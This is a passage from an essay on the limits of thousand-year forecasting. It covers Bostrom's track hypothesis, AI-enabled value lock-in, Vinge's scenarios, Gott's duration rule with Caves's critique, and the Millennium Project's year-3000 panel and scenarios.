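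The hypothesis depends on the superintelligence keeping its values. Bostrom thought it would. He argued that a superintelligence need not have human psychology, so its intelligence would not necessarily make it rebel in favour of some worthier purpose. It could coherently aim to turn the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anyone would build one with that goal.

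He acknowledged that its builders might give it unintended values by mistake, but he described this as a serious error and set it aside. This is the hardest case for forecasters to set aside, because people's stated values suggest a fairly short list of tracks the future could follow, while a machine's values may differ from what its makers intended in countless ways. If such mistakes are likely, knowing the makers' values is much less helpful for prediction.

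Bostrom also thought that someone who knew which values would win might still be unable to work out what arrangement of matter best satisfied them. For example, a forecaster might know that the universe would contain as much pleasure as possible and still have no idea what it would look like. Bostrom therefore allowed that later beings might in one sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, even though humans could usefully predict much of what they do.

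### Could AI make the far future easier to predict?

The track hypothesis reverses Vinge's conclusion, because it holds that superintelligence could settle the future for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman later argued in more detail that advanced AI could allow lock-in, in which values or institutions stay fixed for millions of years or longer.

Human institutions drift partly because people die and their successors interpret the founders' wishes differently. A digital system could store a detailed statement of its values and copy it almost perfectly. Suppose it keeps three copies and regularly corrects any bit that disagrees with the other two. If each copy of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of changing between checks, the chance that at least two copies of a given bit change is about three in a trillion. AI systems could then run the institutions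 that enforce those values, without ageing or being replaced by a generation with different views.

The philosopher William MacAskill, of the research group Forethought, argued in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to give people a chance to affect the course of the future for a very long time. His summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, lists developments that could do this, including institutions enforced by AI, a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space, the first immortal beings, and the ability to design new beings or permanently alter oneself. He added that he was not very confident that such events would occur.

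Space settlement could preserve an early division of territory. MacAskill points out that if a star system is much easier to defend than to conquer, its first owners could in principle keep it indefinitely. They might trade some systems or give them away, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the original one.

In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) describes how a short period of control could become a long one, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". A world government might at first be able to secure its power for only a limited time. If it uses that time to develop better means of staying in power, it can extend its rule, then repeat the process. It could in this way rule for a thousand years without ever securing its power that far in advance.

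Lock-in would make the future more predictable after it happened, but it would not help anyone today predict which values would prevail. Suppose two sets of values each have a 50% chance of being permanently locked in by 2126. A forecaster today can give neither more than 50%, but she is as certain about 3026 as about 2126, because her uncertainty stops growing after lock-in. Her margin of error levels off, as it does for mean-reverting quantities, except that the long-run level depends on which values are locked in.

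Some readers of MacAskill's summary thought he had the effect of self-modification backwards. One commented on the LessWrong version that designing new beings would be like faster evolution, and that any groups that locked in their values would lose to groups that could still change. The objection is strong if many groups compete on equal terms, but weak if a single power already controls everyone who might compete with it.

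Values may also be hard to keep fixed while technology advances. People often have to answer philosophical questions before they can decide how to use a new invention, and their answers may change what they value. Error correction can preserve the exact wording of a goal, but it does not settle what that wording implies in circumstances its writers never imagined.

Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objects that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would meet expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years, so its control would not last forever. This counts against claims that lock-in would be permanent, but a forecast for 3026 only requires it to last about a thousand years.

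Keeping control for even a thousand years would be hard for a regime. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing control each year, it has only about a 41% chance of lasting 900 years. For a 90% chance, the yearly risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 8,500. There is no record of an AI-run institution from which to estimate that risk.

A reliable way to influence which values become fixed would be useful. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) surveys possible actions, but presents them as brief proposals that nobody has vetted in depth.

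### When the transition might come

Most of the dates proposed in this debate for the transition fall within the first hundred of the thousand years. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century, but none appeared. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. More recently, MacAskill gave odds of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would begin within ten years.

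Doubts about such dates rarely answer Vinge's objection. Whether the transition comes in 2035 or 2125, at least 900 years of a thousand-year forecast would follow it. Even a sceptic who thinks the chance is only 0.3% a year would, if that chance stayed the same, give it about a 26% chance within a century and a 95% chance by 3026. To answer the objection on timing alone, a forecaster needs good reason to think that superintelligence will take more than a thousand years or never come.

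### Vinge's world without the transition

Vinge took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. In *Singularity* (Vinge 1998), he ranked a very sudden transition as most likely. He ranked no transition second, because people might never learn to manage complex software. He devoted his 2007 talk to this second case, and said that if the Singularity didn't happen, planning more than fifty years ahead could have great practical importance.

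In the future he described, software falls further behind hardware. Large projects fail so badly that companies abandon them, and a fault in an automated air traffic system might send a dozen aircraft to the same point. Demand for faster machines then falls, and manufacturers stop improving them even though physics would allow it. People call the period the Age of Failed Dreams.

Vinge had earlier invented a rule to go with this future, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Going from a thousand times today's power to ten thousand times would then help no more than the first tenfold increase. He did not claim that the rule was true. He would bet on it if programmers kept designing systems by deterministic engineering, but would expect the transition if they turned to less predictable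 methods that resembled biology. Engineers now train large neural networks on data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, which looks more like the less predictable methods.

Vinge then sketched three histories, all assuming that nobody ever travels faster than light. He drew them on a graph of human population against the power of the largest single machine or energy source, covering about 50,000 years into the past and the same into the future. In his account, the curve so far rises from fewer than 100,000 people and 0.3 kilowatts to billions of people and power plants of 13 gigawatts.

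In "A Return to MADness", environmental stress pushes countries back into nuclear confrontation. After one "bad afternoon", humanity returns to the Stone Age and gradually dies out. In "The Golden Age", the population settles peacefully at around three billion, education spreads, and people live long enough to care personally about the next few centuries. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers, and archaeologists become heroes because they can recover lost tools.

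Vinge thought the Wheel of Time, with its collapses and recoveries, much more plausible than the Golden Age. He also admitted that people know almost nothing about how deep the collapses would be or how long recovery would take, except that the worst might kill everyone. His ranking of the two futures therefore has little evidence behind it. It applies only if superintelligence never arrives, and he gave no figure for how much likelier the Wheel of Time would then be.

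Vinge blamed part of this ignorance on humanity having only one history to observe. There are no thousands of civilisations to compare in the way that doctors, in the Framingham study of heart disease, followed thousands of people for decades to learn which habits are dangerous. He hoped that self-sufficient settlements beyond Earth would eventually provide more histories, and that over the centuries they could tell each other by radio which risks had proved deadly. The settlements would also make it harder for one disaster to kill everyone.

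## Predicting what will happen without knowing how or when

The main reply to the charge of futility is that some outcomes are easier to foresee than the events that lead to them. The novelist H. G. Wells made this case in *The Discovery of the Future* (Wells 1913), the text of a lecture he gave at the Royal Institution in 1902. He pointed out that geologists, by asking what had caused familiar stones and fossils, had learned about creatures and landscapes that no human ever saw. Wells thought scholars could similarly reason forward from present causes to their effects.

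The comparison with geology is weaker than it looks, because past events leave traces. A geologist who misreads one fossil can correct the mistake with another. A forecaster has no traces of future events and can only reason from their causes, some of which, such as future discoveries, do not exist yet.

Wells expected knowledge of the future to be "general and not individual", so he did not think anyone would foresee individual lives. He compared this to tipping out a cartload of sand. Nobody can say where a particular grain will land, but people can predict the shape of the heap fairly well. He thought many human affairs average out in this way, much as the balls on a Galton board do.

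Wells himself raised the obvious objection that a Caesar or a Napoleon, unlike one unusually heavy grain in the heap, seems to rearrange a whole society, and nobody can foresee the birth of such people. He conceded that if they matter as much as they seem to, only conditional forecasts are possible, but he doubted that they do. The Spectator (1902) reported his view that the world would be much the same if Napoleon had never been born.

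Wells offered no evidence for this claim, and it is more plausible about some people than about others. Several inventors often arrive at the same device within a few years, so losing one of them may change little. The founder of a religion is harder to replace, and more than a billion people may follow his teaching over a thousand years later. In addition, people can predict the shape of a sand heap because they have seen many heaps, but they have only one history to learn from.

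Wells expected humanity to organise itself as a single world state, perhaps in a couple of hundred years or perhaps in a thousand, and it is too early to judge that prediction. He was much surer that the Sun would cool until the Earth froze. Physicists in 1902 did not know about nuclear fusion. Physicists now expect the Sun to grow brighter and make the Earth too hot for life in roughly a billion years, so Wells may well be right that the Sun will end life on Earth, although through heat instead of cold.

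### A known destination

Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose position is uncertain after one hour but predictable after five, which shows that forecasts do not always get worse over longer periods. The example works because the forecaster knows the traveller's destination and knows that the trip takes less than five hours. If the trip took five thousand hours, knowing the destination would be little help in predicting where she will be after five. Anyone who relies on this example to defend a thousand-year forecast has to show that history is heading towards a particular outcome and will reach it by 3026.

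Bostrom also counts ruling out a single scenario as a degree of predictability, though the gain may be small. If ten scenarios are equally likely and a forecaster rules out one, the probability of each of the others rises from 10% to about 11%. But the statement that people *might* live away from Earth in 3026 rules out nothing, so it is not a forecast.

Wells's lecture contains several statements of this kind. He listed disasters that could end the human race, including a collision with a large object from space, a disease, and poisonous gas from a comet or from inside the Earth. He said that no scientist could call them impossible, which was true but gave his audience no idea how likely they were. He then excluded them from his forecasts by what he called an act of faith. He had no more reason to treat their probability as zero than to treat it as 50%.

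### What physics rules out

Physical law gives the firmest constraints. One is the speed of light, and another is heat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If power use grew by 2% a year, after about 460 years it would equal the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth. After a thousand years it would be tens of thousands of times the power of that sunlight, and the Earth's surface would be hotter than molten rock.

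A forecaster can therefore be almost certain that energy use on Earth will not keep growing by 2% a year until 3026. Average growth will have to be below about 0.9% a year, the rate at which energy use would equal incoming sunlight after a thousand years. Either growth will slow greatly or people and machines will use most of their energy away from Earth. This forecast is informative because it rules out something that a person extrapolating a modest growth rate might have expected. It does not show which of the two will happen, or what will make growth slow.

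Bostrom suggests that the very long-term future may be relatively easy to predict because natural scientists, particularly cosmologists, can study it. But cosmologists study changes over billions of years, so their work adds little to the debate about the next thousand. They forecast that in 3026 the stars and galaxies will look almost exactly as they do now, and the solar system's chaos is far too slow to upset a forecast of the planets' positions. These forecasts are excellent, but hardly any of the dispute is about such matters.

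Some predictions about the distant future are certain but useless for forecasting a thousand years ahead, because the predicted event could take far longer than that to happen. Bostrom notes that a closed system with a finite number of possible states must either settle into one state or return to states it has been in before. Consider a system of 100 switches, each either on or off, that changes state once a second. It has about 10³⁰ possible states, so it could run for about 4 × 10²² years without repeating a state, which is nearly three trillion times the age of the universe.

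### Machines that nobody can build yet

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed using what he called theoretical applied science to foresee technologies. Researchers use computer simulations and established physical laws to work out how a possible machine would behave, even if nobody has the tools to build it. They may also study how engineers could get from present tools to the ones required.

An older example of this kind of reasoning dates from 1903, when the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published calculations showing that a rocket burning liquid fuel could leave the Earth. He had no such rocket, and the first satellite reached orbit 54 years later. He used the known laws of motion to establish that spaceflight was possible, but he could not use them to predict when anyone would achieve it.

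This partly answers Popper's argument about future knowledge. Describing MacIntyre's wheel amounts to inventing it, but a forecaster can know the main properties of a more complex machine, such as a rocket, without knowing the thousands of discoveries needed to build it.

The method does not always give a clear answer. Drexler's main subject was molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would build objects by putting molecules in place. Bostrom wrote that researchers had done considerable theoretical work on it without agreeing on whether it is feasible. A simulation can leave out an effect that would stop a design from working. A conflict with a well-tested law is more conclusive, so the method usually gives stronger grounds for ruling a machine out than for calling it feasible.

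### Bostrom's completion conjecture

Even a sound design may never be built. Bostrom's "Technological Completion Conjecture" is an attempt to infer what will happen from what is possible. He proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. By "possible" he means consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

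Bostrom compares research to sand, as Wells did with people, though for a different purpose. He imagines people pouring the sand into a large box whose volume represents all the basic capabilities technology could provide. Where they pour determines which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. Neglected technologies get easier to develop as instruments and knowledge improve, until a small effort is enough.

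Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop, however long people try. Or people might continue other research but never develop a technology that they could have developed and that was the only way to gain some capability.

He considers several reasons why technology might level off and finds none of them very plausible. If engineers could divide the work into feasible steps, difficulty alone would only delay progress. Difficulty could stop it permanently only if the systems required were so complex that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately, and if this were true of every route to a radically different human condition. A decision to stop research would have to last and to bind every country and underground group.

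These arguments are much stronger for the indefinite future than for 3026. Bostrom says he is not much concerned with timescales at this point, but a thousand-year forecaster has to be. If a capability took 1,200 years to develop, the conjecture could still be true, but a forecast that it would exist by 3026 would be wrong. If people have a 10% chance of obtaining some capability in each century of continued research, they have about a 65% chance of obtaining it by 3026. If the chance is 1% per century, they have about a 10% chance by then. The conjecture could be true in both cases. It sets no deadline, so a failure to develop something by a particular date could not refute it.

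Bostrom also says that obtaining a capability does not mean people will use it in a particular way, or at all. Astronauts first walked on the Moon in 1969, but nobody did so for more than fifty years after December 1972. Engineers retired, factories closed, and governments that wanted to return had to pay for new rockets. People can therefore lose a capability as well as neglect it, and the conjecture does not imply that they will keep the capabilities they obtain.

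A forecaster can combine these doubts to estimate the chance that people will be living permanently away from Earth in 3026. Suppose she gives an 80% chance that research continues, a 70% chance that it then produces a way to live in space by 3026, and a 60% chance that people are then using it. Multiplying these gives about 34%. If she became certain that continued research would produce the capability in time, the result would rise only to 48%, because the conjecture has no bearing on her other two estimates.

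### Competition and selection

People differ, which is one reason to expect somebody to use a capability. The forecast requires only 1,000 people living away from Earth, about one in eight million of those alive today. It would still come true if nearly everyone else found the idea absurd, provided the few who wanted to go could afford it and no government stopped them.

Competition can also turn a minority into a majority. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population and grows 1% a year faster than everyone else. After a thousand years it makes up more than 99%. A forecaster who knew this growth advantage would last could predict the outcome without knowing who led the group or what events it lived through. But if the advantage were only 0.1% a year, the group would still make up less than 3% of the population after a thousand years. So selection is decisive over a thousand years only if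 the advantage is fairly large.

The advantage also has to last, and the group's descendants have to keep the trait that provides it. A growth advantage of 1% a year amounts to about 35% over a 30-year generation, and it disappears if about a quarter of the children in each generation leave the group. Children often reject their parents' way of life, and rivals can copy whatever makes a group successful. Governments can also agree to restrain competition, though such an agreement would be hard to enforce, as Bostrom's doubts about a worldwide halt to research suggest.

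Selection therefore supports some negative forecasts better than positive ones. A way of life that starts with a million followers and loses 1% of them every year will have fewer than 50 left after a thousand years. A forecaster can say with some confidence that it will be rare by then unless something reverses the decline, without knowing what will replace it.

### Extinction and other end states

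Extinction is the clearest attractor, because a species that has died out does not come back. The probability that humanity will be extinct by a given date therefore cannot fall as the date gets later. A forecaster who gives 10% to extinction by 2526 must give at least 10% to extinction by 3026. If humanity survives the first 500 years and then faces the same 10% risk over the next 500, the probability of extinction by 3026, as estimated today, is 19%.

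Bostrom gives reasons to think the risk might fall. Within a few centuries, people may have spread to several planets and survived the most dangerous inventions. In that case most of the risk comes early, and the figure for 3026 could be only slightly above the one for 2526. The existence of an attractor means that the later figure can't be lower than the earlier one, but it doesn't determine how much higher the later figure should be.

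Bostrom sorts long-run futures into extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau near or somewhat above the present level of technology, and a "posthuman" condition radically different from ours. He argues that repeated collapse and a plateau become less likely the further ahead one looks. Repeated collapse requires something that keeps destroying civilisations without ever destroying the species. If each cycle has some chance of ending in extinction or in escape to a higher level, and that chance does not shrink too quickly, the cycles must eventually end.

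That is correct, but the argument has little force over a thousand years, which may include only a few cycles. Suppose each cycle lasts 300 years and has a 5% chance of being the last. The chance that the pattern is still going is 86% in 3026, after three full cycles, and less than 1% after 100 cycles, or 30,000 years.

A plateau might last even longer. Bostrom mentions a stable political system that uses much greater surveillance powers to preserve the status quo, which would be a form of lock-in. His tracks towards worlds shaped by particular values would also be attractors. For each, a forecaster needs to know how quickly the world would reach that condition and how hard it would be to leave.

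### Gott's rule for how long things last

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott found a way to estimate how long something will last while visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. He assumed that he was seeing the Wall at a random moment in its life, which gave a 50% chance that he was there during the middle half. At the start of that half, the Wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. He told a friend that there was a 50% chance the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, a 2000 paper by the physicist Carlton Caves, retells the story before criticising the method.

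Gott (1993) published the general rule in the journal *Nature*. If an observer sees something at a random point in its life, there is a probability x that no more than a fraction x of that life has passed. The future is at least Y times as long as the past whenever the past is at most 1/(1 + Y) of the total. The probability of this is therefore

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y)

There is a 50% chance that something will last at least as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance that its future will be between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For the human species, which Gott took to be 200,000 years old, the 95% range is 5,100 to 7.8 million more years.

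To find the chance that something lasts another 1,000 years, divide its present age by that age plus 1,000.

| What has to last | Approximate age in years | Chance of another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| The human species | 200,000 | 99.5% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 91% |
| Societies with written records | 5,000 | 83% |
| Industrial civilisation | 250 | 20% |
| Human spaceflight | 65 | 6% |

The 99.5% and the 20% are consistent because humans could outlast industrial civilisation. If industrial civilisation cannot exist without humans, the two figures imply a 79.5% chance that humans will exist in 3026 without it. That 79.5% covers more than collapse, since industrial civilisation could also end by turning into something richer and more advanced. The rule concerns only how long something lasts, not what will replace it.

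A worse problem arises when two ages apply to the same question. Suppose a forecaster asks whether a complex society with cities and writing will exist in 3026. The rule gives 83% if she treats the present society as the latest stage of something 5,000 years old, but 20% if she treats it as a new kind of society that began with industry. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. She has to decide which group of cases hers belongs to, and the rule provides no way to choose.

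Knowledge about causes can help her choose. Bostrom points out that humans have survived eruptions, asteroid impacts and other natural hazards for tens of thousands of years, but that the greatest risks now come from human activity. A 200,000-year record is good evidence about volcanoes but much weaker evidence about engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, which have existed for about 80 years. So the 99.5% estimate is too optimistic for anyone who takes those dangers seriously. The 20% estimate leaves out everything people know about how industrial societies recover from disasters, and may be too pessimistic.

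Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, used the age of human spaceflight to estimate how long it would last. It was 32 years old in 1993, so his 95% range for its future ran from 10 months to 1,248 years. This was short compared with his range for the human species, which is much older, and he worried that people would stop flying in space before they had settled anywhere else. He recommended trying to establish a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years. Because his method relies on age, it cannot help date something that has not begun, such as the first permanent settlement.

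### Dogs, plays and presidents

Gott tested his rule on the 44 plays and musicals running on and off Broadway on the day his *Nature* paper appeared. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within his 95% limits. He also checked 313 heads of state and government in power that day. The rule was right about 295 and wrong about 17, a success rate of 94.55%, with one case undecided.

These results are less impressive than they sound, because the top of each 95% range is about 1,500 times the bottom. Caves (2008), in his second paper titled *Predicting future duration from present age*, raised a deeper objection. If someone picks a thing at random without knowing its age, the rule is correct but trivial, implying for example that about half of the things in progress are in the first half of their lives. Once they learn the age, they should use whatever they know about how long such things last, and rule out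 only lifetimes shorter than that age.

If half of all plays run for one week and half for 100 weeks, a play that has already run for two weeks is certain to run for 98 more, but Gott's rule would put the chance of that at 2%. In general, if S(t) is the share of things of some kind that last at least t years, the chance that one now aged t lasts at least another Yt years is S((1 + Y)t)/S(t). This equals Gott's 1/(1 + Y) for every age only if S(t) is proportional to 1/t, which means that half of the things that reach any given age also reach twice that age.

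Dogs' lifespans do not follow Gott's rule. In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and chose the six that were more than ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had a 50% chance of reaching twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that it would not. Gott refused. By June 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had reached twice its 1999 age.

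Gott replied that the rule applies to a random dog, or to all 24, and that the oldest dogs are special by definition. He expected his 95% ranges to be right for at least 22 of the 24. Caves agreed about the whole group but thought Gott had conceded his point, because anyone who applies the rule to humanity already knows humanity's age, just as Caves knew the ages of his six dogs.

Gott accepts that forecasters should prefer records of similar cases when they have them. But nobody has such records for other intelligent species, so he argues that his rule may be the best method available. Caves nearly agrees, calling the rule the "best bet" when a forecaster can identify no time scale. But he thinks people usually can identify one, especially for human institutions. People know a little about how long industrial civilisation could last, such as how long some fuels might last, but far less than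 they know about how long dogs live.

Philosophers have also disagreed about the rule. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, argued that some versions of it conflict with the standard way of updating probabilities on new evidence, and that the argument refutes itself. In 2005 Monton added a note saying he now thought Gott was mostly right when no other information is available. Kierland and Monton (2005), in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, still found problems in the details but defended the idea that, in many circumstances, greater age makes a longer future more likely.

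The assumption that the observer has arrived at a random moment may be false. Sober, in *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, treats it as an empirical claim that needs testing. Gott would not use his rule at a wedding, since guests come to see a marriage begin. Thousand-year forecasts may have a similar problem. People began making many of them after industry had started to change the world within a single lifetime, so the forecasters may be asking at an unusual point in the world's history.

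### What someone in 1026 could have known about 2026

One way to test these sources of constraint is to imagine an informed person in 1026, perhaps an astronomer in Ghazni or an official in Song China, trying to describe the world in 2026. The table's entries are judgments about what such a person could reasonably have claimed with the knowledge of the time, not real predictions.

| Claim about 2026 | What | How | When |
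|---|---|---|---|
| The stars have shifted by about 15 degrees relative to the equinoxes | Right to within about a degree | Wrong | Right |
| People farm, trade, raise families and fight wars | Right | No particular route needed | Already true in 1026 |
| Christianity and Islam have many followers | Right, but far from certain | Mostly unforeseeable | Already true in 1026 |
| People can fly | A possible guess | Probably wrong | No basis for a date |
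| Most workers do not farm | Very likely missed | Missed | Missed |
| A few governments have weapons that can destroy a city in seconds | Very likely missed | Missed | Missed |

Astronomers would have done best. They knew that the stars drift slowly relative to the equinoxes, and al-Battani had put the rate at about one degree in 66 years. That gives about 15 degrees over a thousand years, and the true figure is about 14. They thought the sphere of the stars was turning, when in fact the Earth's axis is slowly changing direction. They could still get the result and the date right because the motion was steady and nothing people learned could alter it.

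In 1026, a forecast that people would still farm and raise families a thousand years later would have been less obvious than it may seem now. Many Christians and Muslims expected the world to end in a last judgement, and some thought it was near. But the forecast would have left out nearly everything that makes 2026 different from 1026.

Applied in 1026, Gott's rule would have given Christianity, then about 1,000 years old, a 50% chance of lasting until 2026, Islam about 29%, the Byzantine Empire (counted from the founding of Constantinople in 330) about 41%, and the Song dynasty about 6%. These probabilities imply that one or two of the four would survive, and Christianity and Islam did. Four examples chosen with hindsight are weak evidence, because institutions that lasted are easier to remember than the thousands that did not.

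Flight is a good example of the completion conjecture. Birds showed that flight was possible, people wanted to do it, and a monk at Malmesbury in England had reportedly tried it with wings in the early eleventh century, so someone could reasonably have guessed that people would eventually fly. In the thirteenth century, a letter attributed to the friar Roger Bacon described a flying machine in which a seated man turned an engine that beat artificial wings. The letter was right that people would fly but wrong about how, and nobody then could have known whether it would happen in 1300, 1900 or 3000.

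The largest changes would have been almost impossible to predict. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Bostrom discusses, argued that until about the eighteenth century almost everyone expected the material conditions of life to stay the same. This was understandable, because technology had advanced so slowly that people could have detected its progress only by comparing periods far apart, and they lacked the archaeology to do that.

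Extending past population growth would have failed, as extending past economic growth would have. World population was perhaps 200 million in the year 1 and 300 million in 1000. Someone in 1026 who had known these figures and extended the trend would have expected about 450 million people in 2026. There are more than eight billion, about 18 times as many.

Forecasters today have the long records that people in 1026 lacked, and they know that technology can transform the world, which removes one cause of the earlier mistakes. But this knowledge also leads them to expect change to continue, and they have no more experience of the next thousand years than the astronomer in Ghazni had of the thousand years after 1026. Living permanently away from Earth resembles flight more than anything else in the table, since astronauts have shown that people can survive in space for more than a year at a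 time. But flying doesn't require leaving home for good, so the wish to fly is weak evidence that many people will want to leave Earth permanently.

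## Forecasts for a thousand years and more that have been made

Around the year 2000, several groups of futurists tried to describe the world a thousand years later. Other experts had already tried to forecast 10,000 years ahead, because American law required the government to show that buried nuclear waste would stay isolated from people. The futurists and the nuclear experts all had to make claims about what would happen, how and when, but only some of the nuclear experts gave probabilities.

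### The year-3000 panel

Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon led a study of the year 3000 for the Millennium Project, a network of futurists whose research normally looks 25 to 50 years ahead. They began in 1999 by giving a panel 19 factors that might shape humanity's future. The panelists scored each factor from 1 to 5 on how plausible it was that the factor would influence human life in a thousand years, how important its effect would be, and how much policy or money could change it. Glenn and Gordon multiplied the three average scores to rank the factors. The table shows some of the results the Project reported.

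| Factor | Plausibility | Importance | Effect of policy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between humans and the environment | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 70 |
| Human genetic engineering | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 70 |
| Abundant safe energy | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 69 |
| Nanotechnology | 4.3 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 65 |
| Control over forces that could destroy humanity | 2.9 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 48 |
| Independent communities in space | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 34 |
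| Contact with extraterrestrials | 2.4 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 26 |

The entry for communities in space is similar to the forecast that people will live permanently away from Earth in 3026. Its plausibility score of 3.1 means "reasonably plausible", but the scale has no percentages, so it is unclear whether that is nearer to 30% or 70%. The wording also did not separate what happens within a thousand years from what is true at the end of them. Panelists had to rate a factor's influence a thousand years from now, but the top score meant "absolutely certain in the next 1000 years".

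The ranking shows what deserves attention, which was the study's stated purpose, but not what is likely. A factor that everyone thought almost impossible could get a product of 25 if it scored 5 for both importance and the effect of policy. That is higher than the 20 for a factor that everyone thought certain but that scored 2 on both.

Glenn and Gordon also asked the panelists to describe in words each factor's likely course over 100, 500 and 1,000 years. The answers show how much disagreement an average can hide. On abrupt climate change, one panelist wrote that humanity would probably never be able to influence natural forces strong enough to devastate ecosystems worldwide. Another expected people to control the climate by 3000 as easily as they set a thermostat. The second panelist reasoned that the weather system dissipates about 10¹⁶ watts, and that if human power use kept growing by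 2.9% a year, it would reach ten times that amount by 2300 and a hundred times by 2400.

The figure for 2400 is about six times the power of all the sunlight reaching the Earth, so the waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable. However, the panelist expected most of humanity to have left by then.

Some people consulted for the study doubted it was worth doing. One wrote that the error margin "stretches to 100% by 2100" and that anything later was guesswork or a wish list. This can't be true of every quantity, since the UN's 95% range for world population in 2100 is only about 12% either side of its central figure. But the commenter was thinking mainly of what hundreds of billions of superintelligent beings would want, and the objection is much harder to answer in that case.

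Another commenter defended the exercise by arguing that early futurists had been better at anticipating what might happen than how or when, and that looking a thousand years ahead removes some of the problems of how and when. This is true of a forecast that doesn't specify how or when something will happen, but Glenn and Gordon's scenarios include many details of both.

### Six stories about the year 3000

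Glenn and Gordon each wrote three scenarios based on the panel's answers and sent the drafts to the panel for comment in a second round.

| Scenario | What is true in 3000 | How it happened | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still Alive at 3000 | Most people live in space and die only by accident or choice | Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and a shared ethics | Disasters speed up the change in ethics in the mid-2100s |
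| End of Humanity and the Rise of Phoenix | Humans are extinct, and machines are preparing to leave the solar system | Nuclear terrorism, wars, disease and technology that gets out of control | Extinction by the 24th century |
| It's About Time | People can travel into the future and may soon reach the past | Travellers on very fast spacecraft age more slowly than people on Earth | The first leave in 2352 |
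| The Great Divides | Ordinary humans, people merged with technology, and artificial life forms coexist | Societies disagree about accepting new technology | The split lasts for centuries |
| The Rise and Fall of the Robot Empire | Technologically augmented people control the robots | Humans sabotage the robots' ability to reproduce | Robots link up in 2235, and resistance begins around 2500 |
| ETI Disappoints After Nine Centuries | Nobody has found intelligent aliens | People search from Earth and then from the Moon | Doubts spread a few centuries before 3000 |

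In four of the six scenarios, people or their descendants clearly live away from Earth. This should not be read as a 67% probability, because the subjects were chosen to cover most of the important factors and to provide good settings for exploring them. The scenarios were also not ranked by likelihood, whereas Vinge ranked his.

The accounts of how things happen are particularly arbitrary. Glenn wrote two scenarios in which earthquakes strike several megacities in the twenty-second century. In *Still Alive at 3000*, the cities are destroyed and the survivors respond with unprecedented compassion, while in *End of Humanity* the earthquakes drive millions of people into a frenzy. Both reactions are possible, and the study gives no grounds for expecting one over the other.

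The dates vary a lot too. In Glenn's first scenario nanotechnology becomes as common as electricity by the middle of the millennium, while in Gordon's robot scenario it does so by 2100, about 400 years earlier. Ray Kurzweil thought even the earlier dates were probably too late. In a comment that The Kurzweil Library printed with the scenarios, he praised their treatment of the issues but said the changes would arrive much sooner because progress accelerates.

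Some panelists contributed scenarios, and Gerald Nordley's is the closest to an argument. He expected most technologies to follow an S-shaped curve, improving slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach physical limits. He thought most technologies people now contemplate would be near the top of their curves by 3000. If he is right, a forecaster can use physics to predict the speed of spacecraft in 3000 without knowing who will design them. Nordley saw that the hard part is predicting when the rapid improvement will happen. His method also works only for technologies with a known limit, and nobody knows of a similar limit on forms of government.

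### The Humanity 3000 seminars

The Foundation for the Future, which helped to choose Glenn and Gordon's panel, also held seminars called Humanity 3000 for scientists and futurists. Two took place in 1999, and a larger meeting followed in 2000. According to the futurist Sohail Inayatullah, who took part, the Foundation planned to keep holding such meetings for hundreds of years, and cared more about the knowledge the meetings would build up than about any one result.

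The participants produced few forecasts that anyone could score, because they spent much of their time disagreeing about values. The physicist Michio Kaku predicted that genetics and artificial intelligence would bring new products, greater wealth and a global culture. The systems theorist Ervin Laszlo replied that humanity had so far developed through control and conquest and now needed to develop through cooperation. Future events could not settle their disagreement, because Laszlo had answered a prediction with a view about what ought to happen.

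Inayatullah warned that the further ahead people look, the more their own values enter the forecast, until the future they think probable resembles the one they prefer. They also return to the most urgent issues of their own day and look for solutions in the latest discoveries. One example from the seminars was a claim that high birth rates among the poor would damage humanity's genes and leave the stupid ruling the world. Its supporters presented this as a scientific forecast. Opponents such as Ziauddin Sardar saw rapid population growth as a symptom of inequality, and Inayatullah pointed to the Indian state of Kerala, where social security and women's control over their lives had helped to slow it.

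Glenn and Gordon's results fit Inayatullah's warning. The four factors with the highest products were the environment, genetics, energy and nanotechnology, all prominent subjects in 1999. Artificial intelligence had no entry of its own and appeared only as one ingredient of "conscious technology", which came ninth. A panel choosing factors today would almost certainly list it separately. This doesn't prove that the 1999 panel was wrong about the year 3000, but a ranking that would change so much in about 25 years is weak evidence about the next thousand.

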